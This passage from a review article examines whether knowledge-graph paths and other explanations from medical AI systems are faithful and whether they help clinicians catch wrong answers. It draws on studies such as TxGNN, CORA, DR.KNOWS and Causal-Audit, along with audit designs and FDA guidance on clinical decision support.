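Here $s$ is the existing score and $s'$ is the score from the new paper. Five papers that each give a triple a score of 0.6 would bring its combined score to $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 0.99. The formula treats the papers as independent, although all five might repeat the result of the same small trial. A weak claim that many authors repeat can therefore score higher than the result of one large, careful trial.

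Some graphs keep more of this information. Li and colleagues linked each fact in their influenza graph to a publication and a passage, kept conflicting recommendations side by side, each with its source, and recorded quality scores for the guidelines. But their graph covers one disease and one class of medicines, and people reviewed what the language model had extracted. Doing the same work for a graph the size of UMLS would take far longer.

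### Checking a graph against itself

A knowledge graph can't independently confirm an explanation that came from it. Suppose the graph wrongly records that sulfamethoxazole *induces* CYP2C9. The system retrieves this triple and repeats it in its explanation, and a fact-checker looks it up in the same graph. The claim's relation would match the one on the path exactly, so $S$ in FAITH's formula would be 1, its maximum. An explanation that correctly used "inhibits" would have a lower $S$, so the checker could rate the true explanation below the false one.

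Such a check can still show that a language model misquoted a triple or added one of its own, such as the facts ReGraM's model generates when PrimeKG has too few. It tests whether the explanation matches the graph, just as a groundedness score tests whether an answer matches the retrieved text.

This distinction matters in an experiment by FAITH's developers. When GPT-4o's response to a MedQA question had a low FAITH score, they retrieved facts from the medical graph and added them to the prompt. Answer accuracy and FAITH scores both improved. The accuracy gain is good evidence that the extra facts helped, because MedQA's answer key doesn't come from the graph. The higher FAITH scores are much weaker evidence, because the model had just received facts from the kind of source FAITH scores against.

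The evaluations by clinicians have a similar limit. Li and colleagues wrote their questions and reference answers from the publications used to build their graph, and Prabha and colleagues took their reference answers from the material they gave to all three systems. If that material contained an outdated dose, a system could repeat it and still match the reference answer. The clinicians might notice the error from their own knowledge, but the reference answer would support the outdated dose.

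Checking an explanation against a second graph helps only if the two graphs draw their facts from different sources. PharmKG and the graph that QA-GNN uses both include DrugBank, so a mistake in DrugBank could appear in both and seem to be independently confirmed. The checker has to trace each triple back to its source, which is impossible if the graph doesn't record that source.

The same problem arises when language models check a graph that language models built. Ahmed and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini to extract triples for *ChronoMedKG*, and both were also among the three models that later judged whether the quoted evidence supported a sample of those triples. The panel approved 87.9% of the cases on which it reached a verdict, but a model that misreads a sentence once may misread it again. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk for *MedKGent* by choosing judges from different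 model families and comparing their verdicts with those of the two human reviewers.

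## What clinicians do with explanations

Some studies measure whether clinicians like an explanation, others whether clinicians rate it medically correct, and a few whether it helps them notice a wrong answer. For the second man on warfarin and the antibiotic, the system answered "interaction", but he was bleeding because of a low platelet count. A clinician could find the displayed path clear and rate all three triples correct, and still accept the wrong answer. To test whether clinicians can check an explanation in practice, an experiment must include wrong answers without telling them which answers are wrong.

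The trust ratings for LMExplainer measured how much raters liked the explanations, while the clinicians who rated responses for FAITH judged whether the responses were correct. Most evaluations of graph explanations measure one of these two things.

### Ratings of DR.KNOWS

*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated DR.KNOWS, the diagnostic system that puts UMLS paths into a prompt. The system works on progress notes, the daily records in which hospital doctors describe a patient and list the active problems. It ranks the paths by attention and uses only the 107 relation types, out of 270, that a physician chose as the most useful for diagnosis. The prompt asks ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for three diagnoses and its reasoning.

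Two medical professionals rated ChatGPT's output for 92 notes, once with the paths in the prompt and once without. They first practised until their ratings agreed well with each other and with those of the two physicians who trained them. They scored reading comprehension, reasoning and recall of medical facts from 1 to 5, and answered yes-or-no questions about omissions and abstraction (roughly, drawing conclusions the note doesn't state).

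| Rating | With paths | Without paths | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 51 of 92 | 46 of 92 | <0.001 |
| Omission | 15 of 92 | 9 of 92 | 0.16 |
| Abstraction present | 71 of 92 | 81 of 92 | 0.03 |

The raters also found the abstraction more effective when ChatGPT had the paths. The improvement in reasoning is small, at five notes out of the same 92. That difference could not reach a P value of 0.001 on a standard paired test, so Gao and colleagues presumably calculated their P value from the full five-point ratings.

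The evaluation measured correctness but could not measure whether clinicians detect errors, because the raters saw the correct diagnoses next to ChatGPT's. They also rated ChatGPT's written reasoning, not the paths, and the two can be quite different. In one case, a path led to cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis that ChatGPT then left out of its answer. Another path led to an allergy to a particular drug, although the patient's note recorded no known drug allergies. On intensive care notes, only about a fifth of the concepts DR.KNOWS selected matched the recorded diagnoses. A clinician who read the paths would spend much of her time on conditions that aren't on the patient's problem list.

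### Experts who judged drug predictions

In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) tested people using graph paths and predictions, some of which were wrong. Their system, TxGNN, looks for new uses for existing drugs rather than answering questions. Given a drug and a disease, it predicts how likely the drug is to treat the disease or to be unsafe for patients who have it. It then displays paths through a medical knowledge graph that connect the two.

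TxGNN has no text encoder that could reach the prediction without the graph, so its paths are more likely to be faithful than those of a fused model. The software gives every connection an importance score from 0 to 1. When Huang and colleagues kept only the connections that scored above 0.5, about 15% of them, the model's accuracy measure barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. This is good evidence that the high-scoring connections together drive the predictions, though it doesn't test any single path.

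Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were accurate. They judged 79% of the predictions correctly when shown the paths, compared with 54% without them. Their average confidence rose from 2.4 to 3.5 out of 5, and 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

Someone who accepted all 16 predictions would have been right 75% of the time. The paths may therefore have helped mainly by persuading people to accept good predictions, with little effect on how often they rejected bad ones. Huang and colleagues write that the paths made it easier for experts to identify where predictions fail, but the accuracy figure combines correct acceptances and correct rejections. They call the study a pilot and suggest a larger one.

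No published study appears to have measured separately whether graph paths help clinicians reject wrong answers to medical questions. Researchers could easily test this by showing some clinicians only the system's answers and others the paths as well, then counting how often each group rejected wrong answers and kept right ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a useful control, in which researchers gave clinicians insulin doses with deliberately scrambled explanations in ten cases without telling them. A study of graph paths could likewise pair some answers with paths from other questions. If clinicians trusted those answers just as much, they would not be checking the paths.

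### Heat maps and biased advice

The evidence on error detection so far comes from other kinds of explanation. The largest experiment predates most medical use of language models and used a system that reads chest X-rays. For this experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

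The clinicians in the study saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw heat-map explanations, which colour the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

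Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps might help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the loss.

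An expert who knew what to look for could have seen from the heat maps that the model was using bones to diagnose a lung infection. Clinicians should notice the stray ethanol in some systems' graph paths more easily than a coloured patch over a rib, because a path names its concepts. But a clinician at work may still miss an error that a careful researcher would find in the same explanation.

Heat maps don't seem to add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. Some studies can't detect harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*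 reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in that study was correct, so a participant who followed it blindly would have done very well.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning is closer to what a medical question-answering system displays. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

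The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those who worked alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's own figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that explanation. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was wrong. For the ranked list, GPT-4's diagnosis is the one at the top.

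| GPT-4's output | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |
| Ranked list | 63.3% | 80.0% |

Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often after reading its reasoning as after reading a plain diagnosis, so the benefit of the reasoning must have come mostly from cases where GPT-4 was right. Part of that benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 13 when it ranked five diagnoses.

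Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but the advantage was not significant when they used only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The second analysis may be too strict, because it leaves out some of the cases where advice made the most difference.

The figures for wrong diagnoses are rough because they rest on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases are not all the same. A radiologist may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the model's influence. Still, this is a randomised experiment with practising specialists, and it gives little reason to think that reading a model's reasoning helps them catch its mistakes.

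### Sources that seem to support the answer

A reader can check a source more easily than a chain of reasoning, because the source exists outside the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on explanations and sources with 308 people, who were not specifically clinicians. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies.

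Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians in dermatology used the sources cited by an AI system. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports rather than a knowledge graph, and cites the passages it finds. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

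Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When they disagreed with CORA, what they did depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
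| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when the sources didn't seem to support it. When a source did seem to support it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the sources. The physicians themselves decided what counted as support, after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the source more generously, although the instructions told them to judge the source separately. We therefore can't be sure that the sources changed their minds.

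The results also show how much a perfect habit of checking sources could achieve. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the sources and the majority decided. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Majority judgment of the sources | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 |

A clinician who rejected every unsupported answer would catch 13 of CORA's 24 errors, but would also reject 25 correct answers. Most physicians thought the sources given for the other 11 errors supported them. A graph path could also appear to support a wrong answer, as the true triple about itching did for the wrong diagnosis of eczema.

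### Can an explanation justify one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map over a chest X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. The clinician has to infer the features herself, and she will tend to assume that the model used the ones she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather have developers validate systems thoroughly, and they see explanations as more useful for examining how a model behaves overall.

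Later reviews make related criticisms. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that explanations often have limited fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation.

The argument also applies to graph paths, though less strongly. The triple "sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9" leaves the reader less to guess than a coloured region does, because it names the relation. But if attention weights selected the triple, she still has to guess how the model used it and whether it counted for or against the answer. She will probably assume that the model reasoned as a pharmacologist would.

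One reply is that validation isn't enough either. The reported counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study. A hospital might find that acceptable, but a clinician treating one patient still needs to know whether this answer is among the one in eight that are wrong, and she can't learn that from the validation figure.

Fok and Weld make an exception for explanations that let people verify an answer, but they give two reasons why explanations of a model's process rarely do. The model may be wrong for a reason that sounds credible, so the explanation doesn't expose the error. Or the answer may be right but the explanation bad, so a person who notices the problem has to work out the answer from scratch.

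A variation on Fok and Weld's maze example fits medical questions better than the original. Suppose a maze has three exits and the computer must say which is closest. A route drawn to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the closest. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the computer drew the shortest route to each exit, but they did not test this. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about a bleeding patient, a knowledge-graph path that supports "interaction" doesn't show that "low platelet count" fits the patient less well.

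The radiology experiment is only weak evidence against this prediction. Ranked lists led to the most copying of wrong diagnoses even though they presented several options, but GPT-4 ordered them by likelihood, which may have steered radiologists to the top item. The lists also gave only a short justification for each diagnosis, which is much less than a route someone can trace. A fairer test would leave the options unranked and present the evidence for and against each.

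The dermatology study is harder to fit into the theory. Physicians scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with CORA, but CORA alone scored 87.5%. Fok and Weld require the team to beat both, so by their standard the sources did not help enough. Fok and Weld could say that these sources didn't really allow verification, but if researchers decide what counts as verifiable only after seeing how well the team did, no result could count against the theory. A hospital is unlikely to let CORA decide alone, so an improvement of nearly 12 points over unaided physicians is still useful.

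Fok and Weld also object to judging people's reliance on AI by how each case turns out. If a system is usually more accurate than the person, deferring to it is a good strategy even if it is sometimes wrong. By this standard, some of the 15 physicians' decisions to abandon a correct answer were reasonable, because CORA was right about 93% of the time when a source supported its answer. But a clinician who sensibly defers in this way will miss many of the errors that her review is supposed to catch.

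### The time a check takes

A check is useful only if clinicians have time to make it. In the TxGNN study, people took an average of 58 seconds to judge a prediction with paths and 18 seconds without them. The extra 40 seconds hardly matters to a researcher choosing a drug to investigate, but it may matter to a doctor who consults a system many times a day.

Studies of clinicians more often measure how long they spend on a whole case than how long they spend checking the AI's answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that was not significant. These times don't show whether the physicians verified the model's output or how long they spent doing so.

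To check the warfarin path fully, a clinician has to look up three triples in a drug reference and find the INR and platelet count in the chart. If each step took 30 seconds, all five would take two and a half minutes, more than a quarter of the time physicians in the trial spent on a whole case. A clinician who already knows the interaction could check only the blood results, which matter more for this patient.

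As a rough estimate from the dermatology figures, checking the sources for all 192 questions would catch 13 errors, or about one for every 15 answers. At a minute per answer, that is about 15 minutes of reading for each error caught, plus the time spent on about two false alarms. That could easily be worthwhile for an error that might cause a serious bleed, but a waste of time for one about a mild rash.

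Chanda and colleagues also required their physicians to rate every source, which nobody does in a clinic. Fok and Weld discuss such requirements, known as cognitive forcing, as a way to make people engage with explanations, though this takes time and effort. Clinicians who aren't required to rate sources may check them less often than the physicians in the study did, and they could check even less as systems become more accurate. If CORA made a fifth as many errors and source checks still caught the same share of them, a clinician would have to check about 74 answers to catch one error, and most people would probably stop checking long before that.

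## Designs that would let a clinician check an answer

A clinician with a minute to check an answer can use only what is on the screen. Developers have tried to make what appears there more trustworthy by retraining the model, restricting what it can write, and having software calculate the answer from the displayed steps. With any of these designs, the clinician also needs information that a knowledge-graph path alone doesn't contain, such as the source of each fact and how well the other options fit the patient.

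### Training the graph part to agree with the whole model

Zhai and Zubiaga measured the agreement between a fused model's graph part and the full model, which they call LM-KG Fidelity. It was only 40% to 51% on CommonsenseQA. Their method for raising it, LKDA, makes this agreement one of the training goals.

For each training question, the software calculates one set of answer probabilities from the full model, $P$, and another from the model with the text masked, $Q$. It compares both with their average, $A$. With equal weights, the difference is

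$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, A)$$

Training then minimises

$$\text{usual training loss} + \lambda J$$

The usual loss penalises the model for giving the right option a low probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters. Suppose the full model gives "interaction" 90% and "low platelet count" 10%, while the graph part gives each 50%. Then $J$ is about 0.10. It would be 0 if the two sets of probabilities matched, and it can't exceed about 0.69.

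| Model and benchmark | Agreement after retraining | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 98.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 98.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 95.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 98.0% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 99.6% | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 97.4% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

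These results look suspiciously good. When Aglionby and Teufel forced QA-GNN to depend on its graph, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 40 points. Here, the retrained graph part does about as well without the text encoder as the full model does with it. Its facts still come from ConceptNet, so it probably gets much of its information from somewhere else.

The starting vectors for the concepts are one way the graph part and the text encoder could agree without relying on any triple. Zhai and Zubiaga say they produce these vectors by running the question and option through RoBERTa, and they keep them in place when they detach the text encoder. If the vectors contain information about the question, the graph part could learn to imitate the text encoder's answer.

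Shuffling the subgraphs of a retrained model would test whether agreement between its graph part and the full model is evidence that the facts matter. If the two still agreed after the shuffle, it would not be. High agreement also does not show which part decides the answer. If the text and the graph both favour "interaction", deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged.

Zhai and Zubiaga's other measure, the Fidelity-Sparsity curve, comes closer to testing a displayed explanation. They rank the concepts by attention weight, remove them from the last graph layer a few at a time, and plot accuracy against the share removed. If the top-ranked concepts matter, accuracy should fall quickly. Removing a tenth of the concepts left the original QA-GNN's accuracy fairly steady but lowered the retrained model's by around 10%.

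Part of that fall has nothing to do with attention, because the retrained models also lost accuracy quickly when Zhai and Zubiaga removed concepts at random. But removing the concepts ranked highest by attention weight consistently lowered accuracy more than random removal did. So in the retrained models, concepts with large weights do tend to matter, though this can't confirm any particular path.

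Zhai and Zubiaga tested only general questions, and medical ones would be harder. Zeng and colleagues found that QA-GNN's software links no concept to most MedQA answer options. Retraining might still make the graph part agree with the full model on those options, but the agreement would not be based on any facts about them.

The method takes only about two hours of training on one GPU for models of this size, but Zhai and Zubiaga warn that the extra computation could limit its use with larger ones. A hospital can't retrain a product it has bought, so the developer would have to train the model this way before selling it.

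### Restricting a model to paths in the graph

A prompted model can write a path that doesn't exist in its graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo et al., 2024) prevents this by controlling the model's output as it writes. The software collects paths from the graph and stores them in a prefix tree, which lists every way each partial path can continue.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The software blocks any token that would leave the tree:

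$$P'(t \mid \text{path so far}) \propto \begin{cases} P(t \mid \text{path so far}) & \text{if a stored path continues with } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model still chooses the path, but only from those that exist in the knowledge graph. A second, more general language model then reads several of these paths and writes the final answer.

In the warfarin case, a model that has written "sulfamethoxazole inhibits" can continue with CYP2C9, but not with an enzyme that the graph doesn't list as inhibited by the drug. This constraint keeps invented triples out of the path, which no prompt can guarantee, and the clinician can look up every triple in it.

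The constraint can't correct errors in the graph, though, and it can force the model to repeat them. Suppose the graph contains the false triple "sulfamethoxazole induces CYP2C9" and not the true one. Even if the model learned the correct fact in training and gives "inhibits" a probability of 95%, the software blocks that word, so the model writes "induces". Given the error rates reported for medical graphs, this would happen regularly in a widely used system.

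The constraint also doesn't make the path the cause of the answer. The model processes the whole question before it generates the path, and "interaction" may already be the likely answer because warfarin, this antibiotic and bleeding often appear together in the training text. The model then only has to generate a path that ends there, and in a dense medical graph it could probably generate one that ends at "liver failure" too. The second model may also have learned the answer in training and give it whatever the paths contain.

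A developer can test whether the path decides the answer by making the first model write a path to "low platelet count" and giving the second model only that path. If the second model still answers "interaction", the path did not decide the answer. If it switches, the path does influence the answer, but this patient's INR of 7 should have made the model hesitate.

Answer options that aren't linked to the knowledge graph are a problem here too, because the system must either skip them or rely on the language model's memory. A clinician would need to know which it did.

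### Calculating the answer from the chain

An explanation is certain to be faithful if software calculates the answer from it alone. *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for one narrow type of question, namely whether a change in one thing makes another more or less likely.

Starting from the change, their system prompts a language model for up to three direct effects, each marked as an increase or a decrease. It keeps the two most promising and repeats this for up to four steps, looking for chains that reach the outcome. It uses another prompt to check whether each link would hold if someone deliberately changed its first item. Each link gets a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system drops any chain whose confidences multiply to less than 0.6.

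The rest is arithmetic. Suppose the question is whether taking sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding more likely in a patient on warfarin. The confidences are invented.

| Link | Sign | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfamethoxazole lowers CYP2C9 activity | −1 | 0.90 |
| CYP2C9 activity lowers the level of warfarin | −1 | 0.90 |
| The level of warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +1 | 0.95 |

The signs multiply to +1, so the chain favours "more", with a confidence of about 0.77. If the first link wrongly listed sulfamethoxazole as raising CYP2C9 activity, that one word would change the product to −1 and the chain would favour "less". A clinician can work this out on paper.

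When there are several chains, the software adds up the weights of those that favour "more" ($W^+$) and those that favour "less" ($W^-$). With $n$ chains, its confidence in the result is, apart from a tiny constant,

$$C = \frac{|W^+ - W^-|}{W^+ + W^-} \times \log(1 + n)$$

The warfarin chain alone gives $C \approx 0.69$. Suppose the model adds a second chain, in which the antibiotic clears the infection and infection itself raises the risk of bleeding, with a combined confidence of 0.65. This chain supports "less" and lowers $C$ to about 0.09. If $C$ is below a set threshold, the language model is given the chains and chooses the answer. The chains are then only text in a prompt, so the usual doubts about prompted models apply. An auditor would have to find out how often the answer comes from the language model rather than the arithmetic.

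Lan and colleagues tested the system on 200 medical questions with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Language model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 59.5% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 40.0% | 74.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 42.5% | 52.5% | 81.5% |

The gains are very large for two models and negligible for the third. The scores are probably too high, because Lan and colleagues report the best of several attempts. If a question counts as correct when any attempt gets it right, guessing twice at random on two-option questions would score 75% on average. The other methods presumably had the same advantage, so the comparison may still be fair.

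The answer key is a bigger problem. Lan and colleagues built it from patient records by comparing how often a disease occurs with and without a finding, and they acknowledge that this measures association, not cause. Many findings are symptoms, which don't cause the disease, so for those questions the system has to make up a causal chain from the finding to the disease.

Their worked example shows this. The question is whether Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, is more or less likely if a patient has noticed no new fatigue or muscle aches. The system found these chains.

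| Chain, starting from the absence of fatigue and aches | Favours |
|---|---|
| Lowers overall health; better health raises the probability of Chagas disease | Less |
| Raises risk factors; risk factors raise the probability of Chagas disease | More |
| Raises risk factors; these raise the probability of infection; a higher probability of infection lowers that of Chagas disease | Less |

The system answered "less", which matches the answer key. But feeling well doesn't lower a person's health, good health doesn't make Chagas disease more likely, and a higher chance of infection doesn't make an infectious disease less likely. The language model that audited these links gave them confidences of about 0.9 to 1.0. If we correct only the last link of the third chain, two chains favour "more" and one favours "less", so the system would probably get the question wrong.

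The audit result is poor, but the design is quite good because a doctor could spot these errors in seconds. The links are plain claims, and the answer follows from them by a known rule. The system's weakness is that a language model both supplies and judges every link, with no outside source. A developer could instead take the links from a graph with citations, so that each link would have a source and the answer would still follow from the chain.

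Even so, the method would fit only some medical questions. It can calculate that the antibiotic makes bleeding more likely, but it can't calculate that the interaction is the most likely cause of one man's bleeding, because that depends on how well each alternative explanation fits his results. It is also slow. With the published settings, a question can take 7 requests for new links and produce up to 21 proposals before the software audits any chains. Lan and colleagues advise treating the output in healthcare as supportive signals, not definitive clinical conclusions.

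### What the screen should show

None of these designs gives the clinician everything she needs, but some of what is missing is easy to add. The invented entries below show how a more useful screen might list the facts for the man with an INR of 7.

| Fact | Origin | Effect on the answer when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9 | Graph; drug reference, 2025 edition | Often changes to "liver failure" |
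| CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin | Graph; drug reference, 2025 edition | Sometimes changes to "liver failure" |
| Warfarin can cause haemorrhage | Language model; no source | No change |
| "Missed doses" | No concept found in the graph | Not tested |

With the source and date, a clinician can open the right page of the reference and see whether it is out of date. Balanos and colleagues already attach a source file to each triple in KGRAG-Ex, so this is practical when developers build a graph from documents. It is much harder for a graph like PrimeKG, whose triples have no citations.

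The third row labels a fact as coming from the language model. The fact is true, but the clinician should trust it less than a fact from a reference work. A system like ReGraM, which puts its own proposals under the heading "Verified Facts", would need to keep this label in the final answer.

The last row has no path because the software didn't recognise the phrase "missed doses". A reader may take the missing path as evidence against that option, but it isn't, and she has to judge the option without help from the graph.

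The right-hand column shows what the answer changed to, as in "Changes to liver failure." This wording is harder to misread than that of KGRAG-Ex, which names the "most important" condition. "Most important" sounds like support even when the condition led the model to a wrong answer.

The screen should also set out the evidence for every option. The next table does this for both men on warfarin.

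| Option | Finding that would favour it | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | INR above the target of 2 to 3 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Low platelet count | Very few platelets | Not recorded | Almost none |
| Liver failure | Abnormal liver tests, usually with a raised INR | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Missed doses | INR below the target | 7 | 2.4 |

### What the clinician can check at the bedside

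She should start with the patient's results, because they are quick to read and can overturn the answer on their own. The first man's INR of 7 fits the interaction and rules out missed doses, which would have lowered it. Liver failure can also raise the INR, but he had taken warfarin for years without trouble and started the antibiotic six days before the bleeding. That timing favours the interaction.

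The clinician next looks up the patient's platelet count and liver tests, which are marked "not recorded", or orders them. She needs the triples only after that, and she can skip them if she already knows about the interaction. If she doesn't, she looks up one fact, that the antibiotic raises the effect of warfarin, and leaves the enzyme for later.

For the second man, the INR and the platelet count are enough for her to reject the answer "interaction" without looking up any triples.

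She can do all of this for these two patients without knowing whether the system used the path. She needs to know this when she decides how closely to check the next fifty answers, and for that she relies on tests that somebody ran before she received the system.

### What a developer or auditor must test beforehand

The auditor changes one thing at a time and asks each version of the question repeatedly, because many systems' answers vary by chance. These invented figures show how often two systems answer "interaction" in the first man's case.

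| Version of the input | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96% | 96% |
| An irrelevant triple deleted | 95% | 96% |
| The triple "sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9" deleted | 91% | 96% |
| "Inhibits" changed to "induces" | 54% | 95% |
| All triples replaced with another question's | 89% | 95% |
| INR changed to 2.4 and platelets to almost none | 12% | 93% |

System A uses the triple. Deleting it makes little difference, probably because the language model can supply the fact without the graph, but reversing it has a large effect. System B gives the same answer whatever the graph contains and, worse, whatever the blood tests show. For the first man, both systems would show the same correct answer and the same true path, so no clinician could tell the systems apart.

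The second row is a control. Without it, the auditor couldn't tell whether a change came from losing a particular fact or from any disturbance to the prompt. A reversed triple is false, and a system might reasonably ignore it because it contradicts what the model has learned. "No change" in the row with the reversed triple is therefore weaker evidence than a large change.

One test case is also far too few. If an auditor changes the decisive blood result in 300 questions and every answer takes the change into account, the auditor can be fairly confident that the system would fail to do so in fewer than about 1 in 100 similar questions. A serious hazard might require a lower failure rate, and confirming that would take a much larger test.

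A clinician's test results apply only to the version she tested. A new release of the graph can change the linked concepts for nearly every question, so the developer has to name the release, which the developers of most systems Zeng and colleagues reviewed don't do. The developer should also report how often linking fails and how often the system uses the language model's memory instead of the graph.

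Some of this testing could be done live for each answer. With a path of three triples, the software could run the original question five times, then five more times with each triple removed. That makes 20 calls to the language model, about as many as KGRAG-Ex needs. This would be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis but hard to justify for every routine query, and a busy clinician would have to wait for the results.

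### What the FDA asks for

US law already has a criterion similar to whether a clinician can check an answer, which is that professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Software that fails this test can still be legal, but it remains a device subject to FDA oversight. The FDA lists the current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, as final.

To meet the criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

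- the intended users and patients
- the input data it needs, and why they are relevant
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, with the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

It also recommends that developers identify their sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline, and put the most relevant information first so that users aren't overloaded. A developer may choose another approach that allows independent review.

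Much of the screen described above would help to meet them. The dated sources and the entries for unrecorded results do so directly. Listing rival options helps with a separate criterion, under which the FDA expects software to offer options instead of directing the professional's judgment. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

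The guidance is much less clear on whether a displayed path must be the system's actual reason. The FDA says it helps a professional to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient", and its examples include matching the patient's data to criteria in a guideline. Rule-based software can show this exactly. A strict reading would require a faithful explanation from a fused or prompted model too, but the recommendations on independent review don't include a test of whether changing a fact changes the answer. A developer could probably argue that a true, well-sourced path gives the professional enough to review, even if the model never used it.

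In January, the law firm Covington listed AI among the subjects that the revised guidance did not cover, although the guidance does name AI techniques among the methods that developers may have to summarise. The FDA spoke briefly about language models at a town hall in March, saying that software that uses one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review (transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The agency does not recommend specific usability tests to show this, but it may ask for such evidence if it has doubts. Developers could sensibly offer an experiment that mixes in wrong answers and counts how many of them clinicians reject.

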